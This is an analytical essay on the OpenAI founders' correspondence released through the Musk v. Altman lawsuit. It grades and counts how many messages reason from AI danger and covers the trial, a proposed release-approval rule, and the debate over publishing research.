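# How much safety reasoning appears in AI founders' private correspondence

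## The OpenAI founders, their dispute and the documents released

Eleven people founded OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit research lab in 2015, and they presented it as the careful alternative to the big technology companies. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the two best known founders, had agreed that year to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google or Facebook would, according to trial evidence that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described. In April 2016, a New York Times reporter asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's fears about AI hysterical. Musk drafted an answer that recommended caution and a wide distribution of AI's power, and ended it with "That is why we created OpenAI." The draft is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong of the founders'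 messages from 2015 to 2022 (the email archive).

A statement like that is weak evidence of motive by itself, because someone who feared AI would make it, and so would someone who had noticed that talk of safety attracts staff and donations. Private writing is better evidence because the founders had less to gain by performing for each other, though they still had some reason to when emailing the man who funded them. Since 2024, lawsuits and leaks have made much of that writing public. How much of it gives a danger from AI as a reason for choosing one course over another, and how much concerns control, money, hiring and rivals?

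Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Nobody had built it in 2015, and the founders wrote about it as something they might build themselves. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, though when Musk worried in November 2015 about "the alignment of incentives", he meant how the lab would pay its staff. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Solving alignment would not remove all of that risk, since a perfectly obedient system could still do enormous harm if its owner wanted it to.

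### The people

Most of the released correspondence passed between four of the eleven founders.

Musk already ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He co-chaired OpenAI until 2018 and gave it $38 million over several years. Altman, who ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and coaches startups, proposed the lab. He later became its chief executive and still holds the job. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, left in 2015 to help start OpenAI, and is now its president. His private journal became some of the most contested evidence in the case. Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher whom the others recruited from Google, provided much of the scientific direction and was usually the one who told Musk what the research would need next.

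*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) describes Shivon Zilis, who was not a founder, as the liaison between Musk and the lab. During the 2017 negotiations she met Brockman and Sutskever, wrote up their worries for Musk, and carried messages back. She joined OpenAI's board after Musk left it and stepped down as he prepared to launch a competitor. She also had children with Musk, which became public only in 2022. Several of the 2017 messages are her summaries of other people's views, so the wording is often hers, and a single phrase is weak evidence of what those people thought.

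### From the first emails to the split

Altman opened the correspondence on the evening of May 25, 2015. He told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

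By June 24 Altman had a plan for seven to ten researchers, a spare YC building in Mountain View, and a governing board of Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. By November the proposed board had changed to Altman, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to join later.

In November 2015 the founders had still not settled the lab's legal form, which later became a central issue in the lawsuit. In one email that month, Musk suggested an independent nonprofit that would put any surplus into its own reserves. In another, on November 20, he wrote that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The founders chose a nonprofit. They filed its articles of incorporation on December 8, with a clause stating that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any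 person", and announced OpenAI on December 11.

The arrangement lasted about a year and a half. According to OpenAI, the team changed its mind in early 2017, when its work on an AI player for the video game Dota convinced it that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than donations seemed likely to cover. That summer Musk and the others agreed that the next step was a for-profit company, and on September 15 Musk registered one, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). The talks broke down the same month because Musk wanted control of the new company and the others refused.

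Most of this sequence comes from OpenAI, which was a party to the dispute and later a defendant. The outline matches independent reporting in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which also says the founders decided by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm and then split over who would run it. Musk gives a different account of the ending, saying he stopped funding the lab because of deceptive conduct by his partners.

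In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google, and by OpenAI's account he saw a merger into Tesla as the only way to avoid it. He resigned as co-chair in February, publicly citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. In March 2019 the remaining founders announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized again, becoming a public benefit corporation in which the original nonprofit holds a stake. It was valued at $852 billion by the time of the trial.

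### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and brought a new case in federal court that August. The main claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned an organization that donors funded for a charitable purpose to private profit. He also accused them of unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of helping. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk's donations came without conditions, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor.

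The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk, Altman and Brockman all testified. On May 18, the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's finding was advisory and not binding, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable-trust claim.

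The verdict rested on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a suit. The jurors evidently thought that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he filed. They answered only the timing questions on the verdict form and never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's mission. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether the founders meant what they said about safety. It also doesn't support what either side said about the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer said it confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attack on a rival, while Musk wrote that anyone following the case could see his former partners had stolen a charity.

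Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only that he said he would appeal, despite its headline. A week after the verdict, his lawyers were still preparing the appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the trial on separate antitrust claims, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). Musk's prospects do not look good. According to Fortune (2026), the judge pointed out that when the deadline ran out is a question of fact, and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. No appeal ruling had been reported by December 2026, so the dismissal stands.

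### Who released what

Nearly all of these documents became public because of the founders' dispute. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, a stage called discovery, and either side may then quote the parts it chooses in its filings. The documents came out in batches, and someone with a case to make selected almost every batch.

- In March 2024, soon after Musk first sued, OpenAI posted a first set of founders' emails on its own website. OpenAI chose them.
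- In November 2024 Musk's side put a substantial number of emails into the court record as exhibits. The email archive combines these with the messages from OpenAI's posts. Its compiler had found the emails valuable but could find no readable collection of them, and so made one.
- On December 13, 2024 OpenAI published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with more emails, phone messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration of Musk's 2017 company. The title is a fair guide to how OpenAI chose the contents.
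- In November 2025 Musk's lawyers disclosed further case files. One was a message of February 2023 in which Altman asked Zilis whether to praise Musk in public.
- In January 2026 newly unsealed filings brought out Brockman's journal. Musk's lawyers had quoted short passages from it. OpenAI replied on January 16 with OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts around the same passages and colors the words that Musk's filing had used.
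- From late April 2026 the court released the trial exhibits, which lawyers for the two sides had selected. For the technology site The Verge, Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, kept a running list, with summaries and short quotations and an asterisk beside each item she thought important.

Brockman wrote the journal for himself, so it comes closer to private thought than any email to a funder could. The public has also seen it in more fragmentary form than any other source. Musk's lawyers quoted single sentences from it, and even OpenAI's fuller version of one November 2017 entry has an ellipsis in the middle. Some of the emails are also redacted. In a message of February 19, 2016, Musk estimates the odds that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, will succeed, with blacked-out passages before and after the estimate.

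Many of the trial exhibits were already familiar. Altman's June 2015 plan, for instance, had been in the email archive for more than a year when it became Exhibit 5. But the first batch also included messages missing from the archive, some of them directly relevant to safety. In October 2015 Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would have to approve the release of anything dangerous. In November Musk called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". In April 2016, asking Nvidia for an early supercomputer, Musk described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI. A count of mentions of danger based only on the 2024 releases would have missed all three messages, which is one reason to treat any count as provisional.

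The files that neither side has used may well contain more reasoning about safety. During the trial, one of Musk's lawyers asked what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist due to testify, could discuss on the stand. Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The lawyers needed documents about promises, ownership and dates, so they had little reason to look for anything else.

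## What counts as safety reasoning and how often it appears

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, about eight times as many graphics chips, more staff, and a decisive lead in hardware. Eighteen months earlier he had written a much shorter email about a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. He argued that if a hard takeoff was possible, publishing everything might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, so the lab should become less open as it got closer to building such AI. A search for the word "safe" finds both emails, but removing the word would leave the July email's case for chips and staff unchanged, while the earlier email's argument depends almost entirely on safety.

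### Four grades

A useful count therefore has to sort messages by the work that the danger does in them. Four grades are enough.

- Word only: the writer uses "safe", "danger" or something similar, and no recommendation in the message depends on it.
- Stated danger: the writer treats a danger from AI as real, but recommends nothing because of it.
- Argument: the writer gives a danger from AI as a reason for or against a choice.
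- Sacrifice: the danger leads the writer to give up something desirable, such as money, speed or a lead over a rival.

Of the four grades, only arguments and sacrifices count as safety reasoning. A passage belongs to one of these two grades if deleting its words about danger would remove one of the reasons for a recommendation.

Suppose a founder writes, "We need 2,000 more chips by March or DeepMind will get to safe AGI before us." This counts as word only, because the reason for buying chips is competition with DeepMind, and that reason would be the same without the word "safe". If the founder instead writes, "The new model writes working malware and our tests keep missing it. Let's hold the launch, even if we have nothing to show investors in June," the message counts as a sacrifice. Without the remark about investors it would count as an argument, and the first sentence alone would count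 as a stated danger.

The grades describe what founders wrote, which may differ from what they felt. A founder could describe making a sacrifice for safety to impress a donor, while another who wrote only "safe AGI" could be deeply worried about extinction.

Other worries in the same emails are easy to mistake for safety reasoning. One is fear of a rival. When Musk wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI would hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", he was worried about losing to a competitor. Another is concern for reputation. In January 2018 he opposed raising money through an ICO (an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens) because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility.

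Fear of concentrated power is harder to separate from safety reasoning. The founders' phrase "AGI dictatorship" describes an enormous harm that AI would make possible, which could reasonably count as a danger from AI. But that danger comes from the system's owner, so solving alignment would not remove it, and dividing up votes on a board would not make a machine pursue the right goals. The count below first excludes fear of concentrated power and then includes it, to show how the choice affects the result.

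### The count

This is a new count, made by hand from the email archive using the rules below. Another reader would probably grade a few messages one grade higher or lower.

- Each email is one message, and so is each turn in an exchange of texts, however many lines it has.
- Musk's bare forwarding of an outsider's email on January 2, 2016 does not count, though the outsider's email does.
- A message enters the count if it describes harm from AI or uses a word of safety or alarm about AI itself.
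- The strongest passage in a message sets its grade.
- A bare "yes" to someone else's argument gets no grade.

Counted this way, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains 85 messages, 16 of which mention safety or danger from AI.

| Date | Writer | Grade | What earns the grade | Intended reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jun 24, 2015 | Altman | Argument | Prefers widely distributed AI because it "seems the safest" | Private |
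| Nov 20, 2015 | Altman | Argument | Board must approve the release of anything that endangers humanity | Private |
| Jan 2, 2016 | Outsider, name blacked out | Argument | Open-sourcing AI may increase the risk | Private |
| Jan 2, 2016 | Sutskever | Argument | A hard takeoff is a reason to share less later | Private |
| Mar 21, 2016 | Brockman | Argument | Might hold back a dangerous technology | Public |
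| Apr 27, 2016 | Outsider, *New York Times* reporter | Word only | Asks Musk to respond to criticism of his fears | Private |
| Apr 27, 2016 | Musk | Argument | AI can turn bad, so be cautious | Public |
| Jul 12, 2017 | Sutskever | Word only | "Safe AGI" introduces a list of chips and staff | Private |
| Sep 20, 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Stated danger | Compare their own mistake to that of experts who dismiss AI safety | Private |
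| Jan 21, 2018 | Altman | Word only | The safety team has doubts about the ICO | Private |
| Jan 31, 2018 | Brockman | Sacrifice | Would not risk destroying the world to win a race | Private |
| Jan 31, 2018 | Karpathy | Word only | Scale is what makes algorithms "scary" | Private |
| Apr 2, 2018 | Altman | Sacrifice | Would stop competing with a careful project that was ahead | Public |
| Apr 23, 2018 | Zilis | Stated danger | Staff worry that AGI may come sooner | Private |
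| Mar 6, 2019 | Altman | Sacrifice | Would merge with another lab even if investors got nothing | Public |
| Oct 23, 2022 | Altman | Argument | The board can cancel all equity "if needed for safety" | Private |

(Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founders and had moved to Tesla by 2018. "Public" marks text that the writer was preparing for publication, such as answers for a magazine or a draft announcement.)

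Of the messages, 19% mention AI safety, and ten messages, or 12%, give a danger from AI as a reason for doing something. One of those ten came from the outsider, and the founders wrote another four for the public. That leaves five private messages from founders in seven years. Altman wrote three of them, Sutskever one and Brockman one.

All three sacrifices are conditional. Brockman and Altman describe what OpenAI would give up if a race became too dangerous or another lab got close first. None of the 85 messages records anyone responding to a danger from AI by giving up money, time or an advantage they already had.

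Musk wrote 35 of the 85 messages, more than anyone else, but the only one in the table is his reply for the newspaper. He raised the subject in private in his "existential threat" message of November 2015, which the archive lacks. His count of zero private messages on safety therefore reflects a gap in the archive, and the other counts may be unreliable for the same reason.

Some of the grades were close calls, and Altman's ICO message was the hardest to grade. He told Musk that people on the safety team were worried about "possible unintended effects in the future", so he wanted to consult the whole staff. If the team feared that the token sale would make AI more dangerous, the message counts as an argument, but they might equally have feared fraud or embarrassment, and Altman doesn't say which.

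The table omits the archive's first message, which Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. That question makes little sense unless AI is dangerous, but he named no danger, and the rules count only what people wrote.

### How far the share moves

| Way of counting | Mentions safety or danger | Reasons from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 85 messages | 16 (19%) | 10 (12%) |
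| Leaving out the 16 messages of ten words or fewer | 16 of 69 (23%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Adding bare agreement | 21 (25%) | 14 (16%) |
| Adding fear of concentrated power | 21 (25%) | 15 (18%) |
| Private messages by insiders only | 10 (12%) | 5 (6%) |
| By length, whole messages | nearly half | about a quarter |
| By length, relevant sentences only | about 8% | about 6% |

The figures for length are estimates, on a total of roughly 13,000 words including pasted documents.

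Weighting whole messages by length gives by far the highest figure, but also the least believable, because long emails cover many subjects and so are more likely to mention safety somewhere. Sutskever's July 2017 email, for example, adds about a thousand words to the "mentions" total because of one adjective. Counting only the sentences that concern safety or danger avoids this problem and lowers the share to about 8%. In the five private messages where founders reason from danger, the relevant sentences total about 300 words, a little over 2% of the archive.

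The bare agreements are all Musk's: "Agree on all", "Yup", "Sounds good", "Absolutely" and "Sounds fine". They show that he didn't object, which is useful to know, but they took him little effort to write.

Counting fear of concentrated power as a safety concern raises the reasoning share from 12% to 18%. This adds five messages: two drafts of the December 2015 founding announcement, Musk's February 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", Zilis's notes on the 2017 negotiations, and Musk's December 2018 remark that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out. In the last of these, Musk states a fear without arguing from it. The September 2017 email from Sutskever and Brockman moves up from a stated danger to a sacrifice, because they objected to Musk's control knowing that they might lose him as a partner.

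Under reasonable definitions, between 6% and 18% of the messages in the archive contain reasoning based on danger, depending on what counts as danger and whether the count includes public drafts and messages from outsiders.

### What the archive leaves out

The archive is mostly Musk's correspondence. He sent or received 73 of the 85 messages, and the other 12 are texts between Zilis and either Brockman or Altman. No message is solely among Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the three who stayed to run the lab. The archive also has long gaps. It contains no messages between September 2016 and June 2017, when by OpenAI's account the team was realizing how much computing power it would need, or between March 2019 and October 2022, when OpenAI built GPT-3. On average, it has slightly less than one message a month.

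The lawsuit determined which of these emails became public. Besides the charitable-trust claim, Musk alleged that the defendants had misled and defrauded him, as Local News Matters reported from a pretrial hearing in March 2026. A year earlier, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion while the case went on, she called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. An email about how to keep a learning system under control would have been worth filing only if it also helped with one of those claims.

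The lawyers may not have filtered safety out, because Musk's side had a reason to include it. A promise to build AI safely was part of the charitable purpose that he accused the others of abandoning. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that his side argued in closing that OpenAI had failed to prioritize AI safety as its founding charter required.

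Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, over hours of questioning, implied that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge. That argument gave OpenAI a motive to leave out any private email in which Musk worried sincerely about AI, and to use whatever made him look indifferent. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reported that Musk was confronted with having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", a remark that appears nowhere in the archive.

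If these motives had strongly skewed the count, the archive's two sources would probably differ more than they do. Reasoning from danger appears in three of the 30 messages that the compiler took from OpenAI's posts (10%) and in seven of the 55 from court filings (13%). This is only weak evidence against a strong skew, because one more such message from OpenAI's posts would roughly close the gap and one fewer would roughly double it. The division is also rough, since OpenAI published some of the emails that the archive credits to the court.

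Redaction is a bigger problem in OpenAI's posts than in the court filings. Eight of the 30 messages from the posts have whole passages blacked out, while the redactions in the 55 messages from the filings seem to hide only names. In the posts, a redaction immediately follows Brockman's July 2017 outline, which ends with OpenAI becoming a "government project", and another immediately follows Musk's remark about humanity's future. The hidden passages could contain safety reasoning, trade secrets or insults, and the surrounding text doesn't show which.

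A redaction mark shows that something is missing, but not how much. In the archive, Brockman's email of January 31, 2018 includes a remark about a possible board member, who headed an organization that Brockman said Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The version that OpenAI published replaces the whole entry with a single redaction mark. The remark has nothing to do with safety, so its removal doesn't affect the count. Transcription errors in the archive are a smaller worry. The compiler used an AI system to transcribe the emails, then checked every one and found one typo wrongly corrected and one email left out.

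The founders also moved some conversations off email. Brockman's message of November 22, 2015 follows up a phone call. In July 2017 Sutskever said his idea for locking up a chip supplier was "best to discuss on a call". On December 17, 2018 Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware in person, since he preferred not to put either in email. In October 2022 Zilis told Altman to call if he wanted more context on Musk's complaint. One commenter on the archive, who had seen leaked emails from similar situations, thought that people discuss power by phone to avoid a paper trail.

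That may be right, but it is only weak evidence of hidden safety reasoning. When the founders named the subject they were keeping out of email, it was money, chips or a deal. If they generally kept such subjects out of email, the archive understates their commercial talk, and safety reasoning could make up less than 12% of everything they said to each other.

### The judge's limits on safety evidence

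Gonzalez Rogers restricted what the jury could hear about AI's dangers, but less than her remarks in court suggest. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated March 25, she allowed three of the four opinions that Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness, proposed to give: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks without further progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She found the opinions on AI's power and risks directly related to Musk's theory of the case.

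She excluded the fourth, that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. It relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, and she thought the danger of unfair prejudice outweighed its value as evidence. At the hearing, OpenAI's lawyer had attributed an estimate of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years to Russell himself, but Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own. The judge also excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's posts from May 2024 about why he left.

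NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyers raised existential risk again during the trial, the judge kept to her earlier order and told them Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible.

The court's rulings on safety can't have shaped the email archive, whose contents were public by the end of 2024, but they could have affected the later trial exhibits. Under the court's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), the parties could use only exhibits already on their lists and had to publish the admitted exhibits each day. So a founder's email reached the public through the trial only if a lawyer had listed it and the judge had admitted it. But the rulings on safety concerned an expert's opinion and a former employee's posts. They did not bar the founders' own emails about danger, and the judge admitted some of them, so the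 lawyers' choices probably had more effect than the judge's on which emails became public.

### When silence is evidence

OpenAI's lawyer made an argument from silence on the first day of testimony. He asked jurors to look for what was missing from Musk's story and to ask why some dogs don't bark (The Ringer, 2026). He was alluding to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog stays quiet while someone takes a horse from its stable at night. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief, because it would almost certainly have barked at a stranger, and people slept close enough to hear it.

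The same reasoning applies to documents if someone who cared about the matter would have written it down, the writing would have survived, and whoever held it would have disclosed it. Let *w*, *k* and *d* be the probabilities of these steps, each given the step before it. A real concern then leaves a visible trace with probability *w* × *k* × *d*, and finding no trace multiplies the odds against the concern by 1 / (1 − *wkd*).

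Silence quickly becomes weaker evidence as these chances fall, as two examples with invented numbers show. If people would write a real concern down 90% of the time, keep 90% of what they wrote and disclose 90% of that, the concern would show up 73% of the time, and silence would multiply the odds that there was no concern by nearly four. If they would write it down half the time, keep 90% of what they wrote and disclose a fifth of that, it would show up 9% of the time, and silence would multiply those odds by only 1.1.

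The 85 messages are weaker evidence than 85 independently chosen ones would be, because the same lawyers chose most of them for the same purposes. If something kept the concern out of one filing, it probably kept it out of others too.

Three messages about safety or danger emerged only with the 2026 exhibits, which is also direct evidence that disclosure was incomplete. But adding only those three to the table would be unfair, because the exhibits also included many messages about other things.

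How much we can infer from silence therefore depends on the subject. The conditions for treating it as evidence come closest to holding for the September 2017 negotiations over control. The stakes were high, Sutskever and Brockman wrote at length, they said they were finally raising concerns they had been afraid to raise, and both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to release what they wrote. In their email, they object to Musk's terms on several grounds, but the risk of an AI system pursuing the wrong goals is not one of them. That omission is evidence that the founders' dispute was not about alignment, though it can't show that they thought the problem unimportant.

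The archive has no messages between Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that excluded Musk, so it supports no inference about what they said to each other without him. It also has almost nothing on the lab's technical safety work. OpenAI had a safety team by January 2018, and its members presumably wrote memos and argued over experiments, but neither side had much reason to file those records in a lawsuit about charity and fraud.

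## The messages that reason about dangerous AI

Altman's email of May 25, 2015 made the case for a new lab in three sentences, arguing that since nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. No earlier message that has come out prompted him to write this. To get from those three sentences to founding a lab, he needed several assumptions:

- Someone will build general AI whatever anyone else does.
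- It matters who builds it first.
- Google would be a worse first builder than the new lab.
- The new lab has a real chance of beating Google.
- Joining the race does less harm than staying out of it.

Altman asserted that AI was coming and took the rest for granted. His only support for the point about Google was that the new lab's technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Ownership decides who benefits from an AI system and who gives it orders, but alignment is a separate problem, and a nonprofit could lose control of its system just as Google could. To show that AI would be safer if the new lab built it first, Altman needed a reason to expect that the lab would take more care than Google and have a large enough lead to do so. He gave neither, except perhaps in his remark that the lab would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

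The assumption about joining the race looks the weakest. Even if nobody can stop AI, governments or companies might slow it down, and another well-funded lab gives the others a reason to hurry. Musk seems to have noticed the problem. In an April 2016 message, an exhibit that Field quotes, he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer. He described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI and added "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". The remark is only an aside in a request for hardware, and Huang replied that OpenAI would get one of the first machines.

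Altman's plan of June 24, 2015 was more explicit about safety. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", the distributed version of the future that "seems the safest". He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", but he didn't specify any staff, budget or test for it.

He didn't explain why distributed AI would be safer. Brockman did so the following March, in answers he drafted for a *Wired* fact checker. He argued that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. That is a reasonable argument about bad actors, provided that defending against an AI system is roughly as easy as attacking with one. It doesn't help with a system that nobody controls, since handing out more copies would only spread the problem. It is also in tension with the goal of being first, because whoever builds the first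 general AI has, for a while, the only one. Altman's answer to that was to have the five board members decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when it wasn't obvious.

Altman changed his plan for researchers' pay between May and June, perhaps partly for safety. In May he proposed "startup-like compensation if it works". By June their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build", to remove some of the conflict. A researcher who earns the same whatever he builds has less reason to rush out something dangerous. But Altman didn't say which conflict he meant, and he may have been thinking of ordinary disputes over ownership.

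Altman and Musk had also been discussing a letter calling for AI regulation. Altman wanted to wait until the lab was running to release it, with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. The delay made some tactical sense, since people might take the letter more seriously if it came from someone building AI. But it also meant starting the lab before asking for the rules that would bind it. Musk replied "Agree on all", and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains no later mention of the letter.

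In the November 2015 email that became public only at the trial, Musk explained why he was joining. If he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He said he would give the lab whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, and publicly admit that he was involved. Under the grades used for the count, this is an unusually direct example of a sacrifice.

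Musk kept the promise better with money than with time. In July 2016 he told Jared Birchall, who managed his money, that he had had "very little bandwidth" to think about OpenAI, according to the exhibit list in *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were still asking whether he meant to spend one hour a week on OpenAI or ten.

### A rule for dangerous releases

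The founders' most concrete safety proposal was a rule about who could approve a release. In October 2015, Altman proposed a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for dangerous releases. He suggested that he and Musk be its first two members and perhaps add three more people over the next year. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, but he didn't say whether "wrong" meant dangerous.

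By November 20 Altman had given the job to the board of directors. He told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. He asked whether that worked at a high level. Musk objected to the lab's close ties to YC and to how its pay plan muddied incentives, but said nothing about the safety rule. OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure, and it didn't comment on the rule either.

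Altman's proposal specified an event that would trigger a decision, the people who would make it, and the document that would bind them, but it still had large gaps. Someone at the lab would first have to notice that a technology was dangerous, and Altman didn't say how. The rule covered only releases, so the board would never have reviewed a system that got out of control during training. The directors would also have been judging their own lab's work, at least until they elected the two outsiders Altman had in mind.

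The founders did not put the rule in the bylaws. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general that August, includes the eleven pages of bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016, about six weeks after Altman's email. They specify who may sit on the audit committee and how much notice directors must get of a meeting. No clause covers dangerous technology or the release of any technology. OpenAI was asked for its current bylaws, so the founders evidently hadn't added the rule by the summer of 2017 either.

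The bylaws gave the board authority over everything the lab did, so the directors could have blocked a release they had heard about, but nothing required the lab to ask them first. The certificate of incorporation in the same filing leans toward release, promising that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

No released message explains why the rule disappeared. The bylaws have an article on administering grants, which suggests that the lawyers adapted a standard text for charities, and they may have left the rule out by accident. The founders might also have put a similar rule in the employment contracts, though the contracts couldn't have referred to a bylaw that didn't exist. Either way, Altman told his main funder there would be a safeguard, and the lab then opened without it.

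OpenAI returned to the idea in December 2023, with guidelines that let its board hold back a model the company's leadership considers safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). This looks weaker than Altman's 2015 rule, under which nothing dangerous could be released until the board approved it. The power to hold a model back has no effect unless the directors use it.

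The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), an agreement over the company's restructuring, lets directors deciding safety questions consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a site critical of the restructuring, wrote that the nonprofit's safety committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve or halt releases. Internal review also depends on executives using it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that former technology chief Mira Murati testified that she didn't believe Altman when he said lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review.

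### Whether to publish the science

After OpenAI's launch, its founders gave interviews praising open-source AI. On January 2, 2016, someone emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem. The writer said there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published six days after OpenAI's launch, for the details and asked Musk for his counterarguments.

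The archive redacts the sender's name, but it came out at the trial. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the court's copy, signed by Demis Hassabis. The outsider in the count, whose objection prompted the founders' most careful safety reasoning, was therefore the head of the lab they had set out to beat. Hassabis had an obvious interest in the matter, since a rival that published everything would appeal to the researchers both labs wanted, which is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it.

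Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within six minutes. Sutskever answered 48 minutes later with a summary of the essay's worry. With its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. A hard takeoff happens, so the first system to reach roughly human level soon far outstrips everyone else's.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, so a builder who ignores safety can finish sooner.
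3. Someone unscrupulous has access to an overwhelming amount of hardware.
4. By open-sourcing everything, OpenAI gives that person the knowledge he lacks.
5. He builds an unsafe AI, and it takes off before anyone can respond.

The first three premises all matter. With a slow takeoff, other labs would have time to notice the unsafe system and respond. If safe AI were just as easy to build, even an unscrupulous person would have little reason to build unsafe AI. Someone without the hardware couldn't do much with the published code.

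Sutskever discussed the takeoff only as a possibility and didn't say how likely he thought it was. He still accepted the conclusion that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

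Sutskever proposed to publish everything for now and stop later, which is hard to defend on his own premises. A lab can't take back what it has published, and a hard takeoff by definition gives little warning, so someone who took the danger seriously would want to stop publishing early, while stopping still seemed unnecessary. Sutskever also didn't say how the lab would recognize when to stop. He may have thought in 2016 that AI was so far off that nothing the lab published could matter, which would be a decent answer, but he didn't write it down.

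How much secrecy helps also depends on what the dangerous builder lacks. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, and that massive computing clusters mattered less. If so, publishing ideas gives the builder what it needs most. By July 2017 he thought that researchers with enough hardware would find the right algorithms anyway, which would make keeping algorithms secret much less useful. He didn't return to the question of openness in his July email.

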